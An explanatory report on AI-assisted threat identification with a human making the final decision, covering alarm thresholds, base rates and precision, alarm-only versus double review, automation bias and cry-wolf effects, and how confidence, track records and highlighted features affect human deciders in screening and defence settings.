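# Threat identification in which an AI classifies the target and a person decides

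## The steps from AI label to human decision

In AI-assisted threat identification, software labels each case and a person makes the final decision. A case may be a suitcase, an aircraft, a traveller's face or an entry in a network log. The label may be "threat", "not a threat" or a grade in between. After seeing the label, the person, called the decider, judges whether the case is a threat under the rules in force. This judgement is called the threat decision.

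Engineers use the term decision-support system for software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the choice to a person. Early systems mostly gathered and presented information, and designers turned to systems that recommend the decision itself only in the 2000s, according to *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023). Armed forces have used such tools for decades. The older military ones follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and people often cannot trace how the input led to the output. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution against the word "support" because in many cases the software appears to weaken the person's role.

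The main settings differ in what the software flags and what the person decides. At baggage checkpoints, software marks suspicious items on an X-ray image and a screener decides whether to stop the bag. In air defence, computers track aircraft and missiles and flag those that appear hostile, and an officer decides whether to fire. Targeting software, such as the systems the US military has developed under Project Maven, searches imagery and other data for possible targets, which analysts and commanders review. Some schools connect their cameras to software that scans for guns and sends each suspected sighting to a person, who decides whether to raise the alarm. In cybersecurity, software flags unusual activity on a network and an analyst decides whether it is an attack.

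### From sensor to record

In all of these settings, a sensor or database supplies data, the AI assigns a label, a display presents the label, a person decides whether the target is a threat, a person or machine acts on that decision, and a record preserves what happened. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses four broader functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a person may choose the action while software does nearly all of the acquiring and analysing.

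The data often come from several sensors in turn. Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections* describes a counter-drone arrangement in which radar detects an object and tracks its size, speed and movement, and an optical or infrared camera then confirms visually that it is a drone. Targeting software may draw on satellite images, communications and biometric data. It matters a good deal whether the person deciding can see any of this data directly. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who combines their own observation with the system's classification, but it also notes that users of advanced systems sometimes have only the output. For example, a screener can check a label against the X-ray image, while an officer who receives only a list of targets has nothing to check it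 against.

A classifier typically produces a label by computing a score and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The label can be coarse or fine. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, built a simulated subway checkpoint with three versions of the screening software. One showed "Danger" or "Safe". Another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for lower-confidence cases. The third used only "Danger" and "Safe" but hid every "Safe" image, so the screener rechecked only the bags marked "Danger" and the software's label was final for the rest.

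The display shows the label and any transparency information, which helps the decider judge the label and can include the system's confidence or the age of its data. *Collaborative Decision Making with Responsible AI* (2024) describes one design. The software determines whether an object is a threat and shows the result, whether its previous result was correct, and up to three indicators of reliability, such as measurement error or model confidence. The user then agrees or disagrees. Designers can also choose whether to show the label before or after the decider forms a first impression. CAOE's *CHIMERAS*, an account of research at Arizona State University with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, describes tests of different decision sequences in face matching and baggage screening. The tests are based on the view that the timing of advice may matter as much as its content.

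Interfaces also differ in which answers they let the decider give. Zhou's participants had nine seconds for each image and two keys, one for "forbidden item present" and one for "absent", so they could not answer "I don't know yet". The cyber-defence framework in *A2C* (2024) allows that answer. If a log matches a known rule, the software identifies the threat and responds without a person. If it doesn't, the case goes to an expert, who reads the context alongside outside intelligence reports. An expert who still cannot decide opens a joint investigation with a collaborator and continues until the evidence is sufficient.

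The action may range from opening a bag to launching a missile, and the harder it is to reverse, the more evidence the decider should require first. An auditor will later need a record of at least the label, what the display showed, the decision, the time it took and, if anyone can establish it, what the target actually was. This last item is the hardest to obtain. In the design from *Collaborative Decision Making with Responsible AI*, the program immediately tells users whether their previous decision was correct. A real checkpoint gets no such feedback on the bags it clears, because they leave with their owners. Misses therefore go unrecorded unless someone plants test items or harm follows.

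### Detection, classification, identification and the threat decision

The common phrase "detects threats" covers four separate tasks. Detection establishes that something is there. Classification determines what kind of thing it is. Identification determines which individual it is, or whose it is. The threat decision is a judgement about danger, and it draws on intent, context and rules that may not be in the sensor data.

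The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018) describes four steps for assessing a small drone. An observer detects an object worth a closer look, classifies it as a single drone, a group or a swarm, recognises its type (such as fixed-wing or rotary), and then identifies its make and model. None of these steps confirms whose drone it is. To determine that, the operator or a leader needs intelligence and knowledge of where friendly drones are flying. Even if software correctly labels a drone a "DJI Phantom", a common consumer model, with full confidence, the drone could belong to a civilian photographer or an enemy scout.

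Organisations use "identify" differently, so people can misread the term in a log or transcript. In the National Academies' sequence, it means naming the make and model. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-01, Counterair* (2019) uses "combat identification" for a three-level process that determines whether a target is friend, foe or neutral, then its type of platform, then its intent. An officer who hears that a track is "identified" may therefore have learned its allegiance or only its model. The Air Force text also defines combat identification as a characterisation "sufficient to support an engagement decision", so the decision itself is a further step.

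Intent is the hardest part of a threat to infer from an object label. Valentino and Wurster (2021), in their chapter on countering drones, *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, hold that a valid threat requires both the intent and the means to do harm. Technical analysis of a drone gives a reasonable estimate of the means, but evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, often from behaviour over time. In the experimental task of *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants watch a set of moving ships and try to find the hostile one. One kind of hostile ship shadows the participant's own ship by moving parallel to it, and another kind hunts it. Participants have to recognise the hostile ship by its pattern of movement, so a single snapshot correctly labelled "ship" would be of little use.

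Whether a crew may fire on a drone that the AI has labelled depends partly on the weapons control order in force. The National Academies list three such orders that apply to drones. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a higher authority. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at drones they have recognised as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any drone they have not positively recognised as friendly. If the label reads "drone, allegiance unknown", a crew that is not under attack and has no order to fire may do so only under "weapons free", which does not require evidence that the drone is hostile.

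How close an object label comes to a threat decision depends on the setting. It comes closest in baggage screening, where a rule bans knives regardless of the passenger's intent, so a correct label of "knife" nearly settles the matter. In a school corridor, a gun that a camera correctly detects may belong to a police officer. The airport face-matching systems that Cohen and colleagues discuss return "match" or "mismatch", which concerns identity rather than danger.

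### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each case's true state and the call it receives together give four possible outcomes. The counts below are the expected results per 100 bags for the 80%-accurate version of the two-message software in Zhou's simulation.

| | Real threat (30 bags) | Harmless (70 bags) |
|---|---|---|
| **Called a threat** | Hit: 24 | False alarm: 14 |
| **Called harmless** | Miss: 6 | Correct clearance: 56 |

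Four measures follow from the table:

- The hit rate is the share of real threats that the software calls threats: 24 of 30, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it calls threats: 14 of 70, or 20%.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, here 30%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 24 of 38, or about 63%.

Roughly three in five "Danger" labels are correct in this simulation, and precision drops much further when threats are rarer. A screener who hears that the system is "80% accurate" may mistake this hit rate for the precision and assume that four in five "Danger" labels are correct.

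The same table applies again to the person's decision. If the software flags a harmless bag and the screener clears it, the software has raised a false alarm, but the workflow as a whole has correctly cleared the bag. If an audit records only the final outcome, auditors cannot tell whether the person corrected the software, followed it, or overruled it when it was right.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

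Automation bias means following a wrong label, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the standard names, error of commission for the first and error of omission for the second. A screener who stops a harmless bag because the software labels it "Danger" makes an error of commission, which adds a false alarm to the workflow's record. Letting a knife through because the software gave no alert is an error of omission and adds a miss.

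Some writers, including Cohen and colleagues, reserve the term "automation bias" for blindly adopting a recommendation despite evidence that it is faulty. By this narrower definition, a person who followed a wrong label with no contrary evidence in view made an error but showed no bias, and the remedy may lie more in the display than in the person. Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of mammograms, but also a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than novices.

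Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a correct label because it comes from a machine. It is hard to observe because it is defined by motive. A screener who overrules a correct alarm may distrust the software, or may simply have misread the image. To separate the two, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students eight reports each from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and varied whether the final recommendation came from a human or an AI. Some other studies count every rejection of a correct label as aversion, so their figures include ordinary mistakes. Malamas and Koutras point out that procedures, legal constraints and working relationships also shape how cyber analysts interpret and act on automated outputs, so a rejected label may reflect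 office policy rather than anyone's attitude to machines.

### Approving and supervising

A person with the final say may be an approver, who must authorise each case before anything happens, or a supervisor, who watches the system and may stop it. Military writers describe the approver as "in the loop" and the supervisor as "on the loop". In practice, no action follows if an approver does nothing, for example because they are distracted or lose the communications link, but the action goes ahead if a supervisor is distracted.

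The term for a person's role is a poor guide to which arrangement is in place. Cohen and colleagues use "supervisory control" for an airport agent who approves or vetoes each face-matching result, while Douer and Meyer use it for someone who sets goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. The terms in US weapons policy cause similar confusion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, with "operator-supervised" ones, which select targets themselves while someone who can halt them monitors them. The directive's central requirement, in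 the words of the U.S. Department of Defense, is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and either arrangement could satisfy it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would go beyond judgement and require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Making a person legally responsible does not give them the means to tell a right label from a wrong one if the label is all they see. Anyone who designs or audits such a workflow therefore has to establish what the person deciding needs in order to judge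 the label, and who is responsible for the result.

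## Deciding when the AI raises an alarm and which cases a person sees

Before a decider sees any label, the designers have chosen how suspicious a case must look to set off an alarm and whether the decider will see every case or only some. Both choices limit what even an excellent decider can achieve.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier tends to give bags with threats higher scores than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. A bundle of cables may score higher than a thin knife seen edge-on. If the designers lower the alarm threshold, the AI catches more threats but also flags more harmless bags. To catch more threats without extra false alarms, they need a better classifier or sensor.

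Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for such judgements, separates the quality of a detector from the position of its threshold. It measures quality as d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. In the theory's standard model, moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′.

Suppose 100 bags out of 10,000 contain a prohibited item, and the AI has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It correctly flags 90 threats, misses 10, and raises 495 false alarms. Its d′ is about 2.9. The table shows the same AI at four thresholds, assuming that the scores for bags with and without a prohibited item follow normal curves of equal width.

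| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Threats missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9% | 20 | 184 | 30% |
| 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 95% | 10% | 5 | 990 | 8.8% |
| 99% | 27% | 1 | 2,715 | 3.5% |

Each extra threat caught adds more false alarms than the last. Raising the share of threats caught from 90% to 95% catches five more threats and adds 99 false alarms for each. Going from 95% to 99% catches four more and adds about 431 for each.

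How probable a threat must be before the AI raises an alarm depends on the penalty for each kind of error. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) describes a radar experiment with a penalty of 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss. If an object has probability p of being hostile, the average penalty is 8 × (1 − p) for raising an alarm and 12 × p for staying silent. Raising the alarm therefore has the lower average penalty once p exceeds 8/20, or 40%. If the penalty for a miss were 99 times the penalty for a false alarm, the threshold would be 1%.

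Most safety-related workplaces put much more weight on avoiding misses than on avoiding false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes this as the "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low and most of the resulting alarms are false. The approach makes sense if a false alarm takes only a moment of someone's time, but less so if frequent false alarms change how people treat true ones.

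### Precision at realistic base rates

At the 5% false-alarm rate, 585 bags set off an alarm and 90 of them contain a threat, so precision is 15.4%. That figure assumes a base rate of 1%, which is far higher than the rate at most checkpoints. TSA, the agency that screens passengers at US airports, intercepted 6,678 firearms in 2024, or 7.4 per million people (TSA, 2025). The agency counted 2.1 billion carry-on bags at its checkpoints that year, so it found about 3.2 firearms per million bags.

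If the AI in the example screened all those bags for firearms, it would raise about 6,000 correct alarms and 105 million false ones. Roughly one alarm in 17,500 would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 3 in a million.

The firearm figure understates the base rate for prohibited items as a whole because it leaves out knives, other banned objects and any guns that screeners missed. Even if one bag in 1,000 contains a threat, precision is only 1.8%. In a laboratory test where 30% of bags contain one, the same AI would have a precision of 89%. A buyer who reads a precision figure in a sales brochure therefore needs to know the base rate used to calculate it.

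### Reviewing only the alarms or every bag

We now add a decider who, working alone, would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. For now, we assume that the decider's errors are independent of the AI's, so a threat the AI missed is no harder for the decider to spot than any other.

In alarm-only review, the decider sees only the 585 flagged bags. They confirm 80% of the 90 correct alarms, catching 72 threats, and wrongly confirm 10% of the 495 false alarms, an expected 49.5. In double review, the AI and the decider both examine every bag, and either can raise the alarm. They both miss a threat 10% × 20% = 2% of the time, so together they catch 98%. They both clear a harmless bag 95% × 90% = 85.5% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 14.5%.

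| | Bags the decider sees | Threats caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 90 | 495 |
| Decider alone | 10,000 | 80 | 990 |
| Alarm-only review | 585 | 72 | 49.5 |
| Double review | 10,000 | 98 | 1,435.5 |

Alarm-only review catches fewer threats than either the AI or the decider would catch alone, but it gives the decider much less work and produces very few false alarms. The 10 threats that the AI misses never reach the decider, so even a perfect decider could catch no more than 90. Designers can lower the threshold so that more threats reach the decider. At the 99% setting in the earlier table, the decider would see 2,814 bags and catch about 79 threats, still slightly fewer than when working alone.

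Besides the false alarms, double review has the drawback that the decider can add alarms but cannot cancel them, because the AI's flag is enough to stop a bag. If the decider instead makes the final decision on every bag, the result depends on how they use the label and can be well below 98%.

In practice, the AI's and the decider's errors are rarely independent, since a knife hidden behind a dense object is hard for both to see. Suppose the decider still catches 80 threats overall but only five of the 10 that the AI misses. Double review then catches 95 instead of 98, so five threats get through instead of two. Alarm-only review catches 75 instead of 72, because more of the threats the decider catches are in flagged bags. If the decider misses every threat that the AI misses, double review catches 90, the same as the AI alone.

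The AI and the decider can also share false alarms. If the clutter that causes the AI's false alarms also leads the decider to confirm 40% of them, alarm-only review produces 198 false alarms, four times as many as before. An auditor therefore needs to know how the decider performs on the AI's errors, which the decider's overall hit rate does not show.

Airports are moving towards alarm-only review, in which officers see only the images that trigger an alarm. *Beyond the Checkpoint* (CATSA, June 2026) describes preliminary tests of this approach by Canada's airport screening authority, which expects it to focus officers' attention on higher-risk images. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the European certifying body, ECAC, has approved the detector for alarm-only review. ECAC's list of approved systems (ECAC, 2026),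 updated in July, also includes software from SeeTrue.

CATSA's reasoning has some merit, since in the running example 15% of the flagged bags contain a threat, compared with 1% of all bags. But alarm-only review depends mainly on the AI missing few threats, and there is still little evidence on how many it misses. According to the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), an independent assessment found that a shortage of training data was slowing progress and that performance and testing standards were unclear.

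### Two messages, four messages or hidden images

Designers also choose how finely to grade the alarm. Zhou's 2026 experiment simulated a subway checkpoint and compared three formats: a two-message alarm, a four-message alarm and a version that hid every "Safe" image. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed data from 18. The software was right 70% of the time for six of them, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six. Each person knew the software's accuracy and judged 100 images in each format.

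With the two-message alarm, people and software together did better than the software alone at every accuracy level tested, but the advantage shrank as the software improved. Their d′ was about 70% higher than the software's at 70% accuracy, 41% higher at 80% and 11% higher at 90%. Zhou explains this by estimating that the participants' d′ without the software was about 2, between the software's 1.68 at 80% accuracy and its 2.56 at 90%. The experiment did not test participants without the software, so it could not confirm that estimate.

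With the four-message alarm, by contrast, performance rose between 70% and 80% accuracy and then fell at 90%, where the average d′ was 1.87. Participants would have done better at 90% by always obeying the software. Zhou suggests that when software is nearly always right, extra messages add confusion and little information. But the extra messages did carry information, because the experiment was designed so that at 90% accuracy about three in seven "Warning" images and two in nine "Possible safe" images contained a forbidden item. Only 16 images in 100 carried either message, and the group had only six people, so a drop of this size needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

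Zhou recommends four messages for less accurate software, and either two messages or hiding "Safe" images for highly accurate software. The experiment supports only part of this advice, since the two-message alarm was significantly better at 90% accuracy but the formats did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. The support for hiding images comes from ratings and interviews, because Zhou did not compare detection in that format with the others. Participants using the 90% version rated it highest on all five measures of trust, although the difference was significant on only one. Hiding "Safe" images amounts to alarm-only review, and even at 90% accuracy the software would be expected to hide three of every 30 forbidden items.

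The participants were students, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. Zhou excluded one person for being less accurate than the software, which tends to make the human contribution look larger.

### Referring cases according to workload

Alarm-only review sends the decider every case above one fixed threshold, however busy they are. Kaza and colleagues instead studied automation that examines a batch of cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to a person. They based their method on the assumption that people make more errors as their workload grows.

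For each case, the method compares the expected cost of letting the automation decide with the expected cost of letting the person decide. The difference is the "referral index":

referral index = expected cost if the automation decides − expected cost if the person decides while handling w cases

For a given workload w, the best choice is to refer the w cases with the highest indices. The automation repeats the calculation for every permitted workload and picks the workload with the lowest total cost.

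If the automation rates an object 40% likely to be hostile, either decision it makes has an expected cost of 4.8, using the earlier costs of 8 and 12. Referring the object to a person with a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6% would reduce that to about 0.8. For an object that is 95% likely to be hostile, referral would raise the expected cost from 0.4 to 1.5, because in this model the person does not see the automation's assessment and would miss 13% of hostile objects.

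The person therefore doesn't see the "hostile" labels with the highest confidence. That may be efficient for sorting radar tracks, but it conflicts with any rule that a person must approve every threat decision. Reviewers following such a rule could still use the index to decide which cases get the most time.

Kaza and colleagues tested the method on a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving objects, read details such as speed, altitude and origin, and followed a decision tree to classify each object as hostile or non-hostile. Following the tree correctly gave the hit rate of 87% and false-alarm rate of 4.6% used above. The automation used a simpler tree, with a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%.

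The first experiment measured how workload affected people. Of its 28 participants, 18 produced valid data. Each participant worked through 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The measured hit and false-alarm rates stayed within 10 percentage points of a simple model in which a person handles 10 objects per round correctly and decides the rest by coin toss. At 15 objects, that model gives a hit rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, so the person is slightly worse than the automation on both measures.

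Two features of the study affect how far this decline applies elsewhere. The system randomly classified whatever participants left unfinished, so part of the decline comes from that rule and not from poor judgement. But the researchers also discarded data from anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed the people the workload had affected most.

A second experiment, with 15 new participants and 14 valid results, compared the optimal policy with a "blind" policy that referred seven objects at random from each of 12 batches of 30. The optimal policy chose how many objects to refer and which ones, and rarely referred more than nine. Its average cost was significantly lower (t = 25.6 in a paired test). The paper doesn't give the percentage reduction for human participants, but in its computer simulations the optimal policy's cost was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's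 in all 25 scenarios.

Random referral is easy to beat, so a third policy in the simulations gives a more informative comparison. It always referred the same number of cases but chose them by their index, and it did almost as well as the optimal policy. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the right cases, and a manager who wants steady workloads would lose little performance by fixing the number of referrals.

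Referral also helps only if the person knows something that the AI does not. In simulations by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (*A²C*, 2024), an AI passed unfamiliar cases to a simulated expert. This raised performance from 37% to 65% on a set of ordinary images, but only from 33% to 35% on network intrusion data.

### How rare threats and false alarms change the decider

The decider's hit rate depends on how often threats appear as well as on workload, but the calculations so far account only for workload. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

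Rarity mainly shifts the person's own threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent", a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare, which may partly explain the shift.

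The size of the shift at a real checkpoint is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues note that many real workplaces provide little or no feedback of this kind. However, the shift at a real checkpoint could also be larger than in the studies, because larger drops in target frequency produced larger shifts and few of the studies went below 1%, where real checkpoints operate.

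Adding a second person may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Both effects would be expected if the bursts made people more willing to report a target without making them better at detecting one. Many airports use a related method, projecting images of fictional threats onto real X-rays, partly to make threats less rare (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022).

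Frequent false alarms make people stop acting on alarms, including correct ones, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport security screeners on simulated X-ray images, with automated explosives detection to help them. When the system had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a precision of 30%, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets.

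False alarms can also do more harm than an equal number of misses. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 people to find tanks in a simulated landscape where icons marked possible targets. For some participants the system left tanks unmarked, and for others it put tank icons over houses. The false icons hurt performance more than the missing ones. Participants' trust ratings changed less than their performance did, so asking staff whether false alarms bother them may not reveal the effect on their performance. Other experiments cited in the paper found the two kinds of error equally harmful, and which does more harm probably depends on the task.

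The cry-wolf effect matters most in alarm-only review. If the decider in the running example ignored half of the correct alarms, alarm-only review would catch 45 threats instead of 72. Double review would still catch 95 if the decider's hit rate fell to 50%, because the AI's flag stops the bag whatever the decider thinks. The example's precision of 15.4% is about half the level at which the airport screeners ignored so many alarms on difficult targets. Hügli and colleagues advise that screeners should have clear instructions on how to respond to an alarm when precision is below 50%. At realistic base rates, almost every system with a false-alarm rate of even 1% has precision below 50%.

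## Choosing what to show beside the AI's label

In the running example, more than five in six alarms are false, but a screener who sees only the word "Danger" has no basis for treating one alarm differently from another. Transparency information can supply that basis. It may cover the AI's confidence in this case, its track record under similar conditions, the features behind the label, the sources and their age, what the system did not see, and other labels that might fit. Any of these can mislead, and some make people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at noticing its errors.

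*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) reports an early experiment on combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid firing on their own side. In it, 91 college students looked for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain, either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whatever the aid's reliability, students over-relied on it more often than they under-relied on it (27% against 13%). Over-reliance leads to many more errors when the aid is less reliable. If people follow 27% of an aid's wrong answers, they make about 6 errors in 226 slides as a result with a 90% aid and about 24 with a 60% aid.

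### Confidence and calibration

A confidence figure gives the probability that the label on this case is right. Confidence figures are calibrated if about 80% of the labels given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested a calibrated system with 131 students. In each of 200 missions, split into two blocks of 100, software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles and the student then chose between them. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these words meant 90% and 60%.

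| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident (90%) | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Somewhat confident (60%) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

If only 35 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations had been right, the software would have been overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. A common summary measure averages such gaps over all levels:

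expected calibration error = sum over levels of (share of cases at that level × |stated confidence − share right|)

Here that would be 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points. But a low calibration error does not make a confidence figure useful. The software was right 75% of the time overall, so it could have marked every recommendation "75%" and been perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

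Many confidence scores are not calibrated. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) took its score from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts a new case into a group of training cases, and the score is the share of that group with the predicted answer, averaged over the trees. This calculation does not guarantee that predictions with a score of 80% are right four times in five.

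Calibration can also fail when the system moves to a new place. Suppose a vendor calibrates an AI on test bags of which 30% contain a threat, and the AI gives one bag an 80% probability of containing one. Those odds of 4 to 1 are about 9.3 times the odds for a random test bag (30 to 70). At a checkpoint where 1% of bags contain a threat, the same evidence multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by 9.3, giving a probability of 8.6%. This calculation assumes that threats and harmless bags look the same in both places, which is doubtful. The operator therefore needs to check the AI's probabilities on bags from the checkpoint where it will run.

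Even calibrated confidence brought no net benefit in the vehicle experiment. Students were more inclined to agree with the software when it was "highly confident" than when it was "somewhat confident", but they were no better at telling whether it was right. They accepted more of its correct recommendations (91%, compared with 87%) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64%, compared with 74%).

Behzad and colleagues found more benefit. Their 272 participants read a table of personal details and judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 80% of cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

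| What participants saw | Average share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's label only | 79.0% |
| Label, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Label and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Label, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, and the choice of display explained only about 3% of the variation in scores. The researchers picked the AI's eight errors so that half were high-confidence. Participants who saw the AI's confidence were less likely than the label-only group to follow the low-confidence errors, but more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases had the same two effects.

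The two tasks differed in how well people did without the AI. In unaided practice, students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the software, while people and the AI were nearly equally accurate on the income task. The income display also used numbers instead of two words. Neither experiment shows which difference mattered.

Low confidence can mislead too. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a confidence display made pilots less prone to automation bias when deciding how to handle ice on their aircraft. But many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. In the vehicle experiment, rejecting all such advice would have discarded 30 correct recommendations in every 50, so low confidence is a reason to look harder at the evidence.

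### Track record under these conditions

A track record gives the share of earlier labels that turned out to be right. The most common version, a single accuracy figure for the whole system, gave participants in the income experiment little help. Such a figure can also overstate accuracy on new cases if it is measured on the training data. The AI in that experiment was 90% accurate on its training cases and 80% accurate on new ones.

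The AI's accuracy on similar cases is more useful to show but harder to estimate. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's mistakes, used it to sort people into groups, and showed the AI's accuracy within each group. The second model correctly predicted whether the first was right in only 66% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, so the groups captured only part of the pattern in the errors. Narrow groups also contain few cases. If 9 of 10 similar labels were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%, while for 900 of 1,000 the range is 88% to 92%. Showing the counts lets the person deciding see how uncertain the figure is.

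In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied the effects of telling people how reliable a combat identification aid is. Chan's *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (2017) cites their work as evidence that information about how a system operates can improve joint performance and encourage appropriate trust. However, *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that in automated driving, high reliability promotes trust but may make people worse at monitoring the system.

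Without a published record of the AI's reliability, deciders have to estimate it from experience. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the sensitivity of such estimates from their calibration. Someone who estimates that a 90% reliable system is 70% reliable, and that a 75% reliable system is 55% reliable, is sensitive to the difference but badly calibrated.

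Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, estimated how far an aid's reliability must fall before people report it. Their 60 participants inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Its reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had dropped. The researchers estimated that half of participants would report a drop of about 10 points within 40 cases. Within 100 cases, half would report a drop of 2.5 points if the aid had started at 75%, or 4.6 points if it had started at 90%.

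Those last figures overstate how well people noticed declines. The fitted model also implies that after 100 cases a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a fall from 75% accuracy when there had been none, and about a 9% chance with the 90% aid, so part of the apparent sensitivity was readiness to press the button. The task is also statistically hard, because a fall from 90% to 85% means about 15 errors in 100 instead of 10, and chance alone typically moves the count by three. Participants were also looking for a decline and checked every output. A busy screener does neither, so the workflow should calculate the AI's record from logged outcomes and flag any decline.

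### Reasons and highlighted features

A highlighted region or a list of features indicates which evidence pushed the AI towards its label. An outline around a suspected blade shows the screener where to look and makes the label easy to check. But these explanations usually come from a separate method that approximates how the model works, and the label can be wrong even when the outline is neat.

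Developers can test whether the highlighted features really drove the label by changing them. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, replaced the top-ranked features of an alert with values drawn from other cases and measured how far the probability of the original label fell:

drop = original probability − average probability after replacement

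If replacing the outlined region lowers the probability of "knife" from 90% to 40%, the region mattered. If the probability falls only to 88%, the outline is of little use in explaining the label. Even when the region matters, the label can be wrong, because the model may be relying on a misleading cue.

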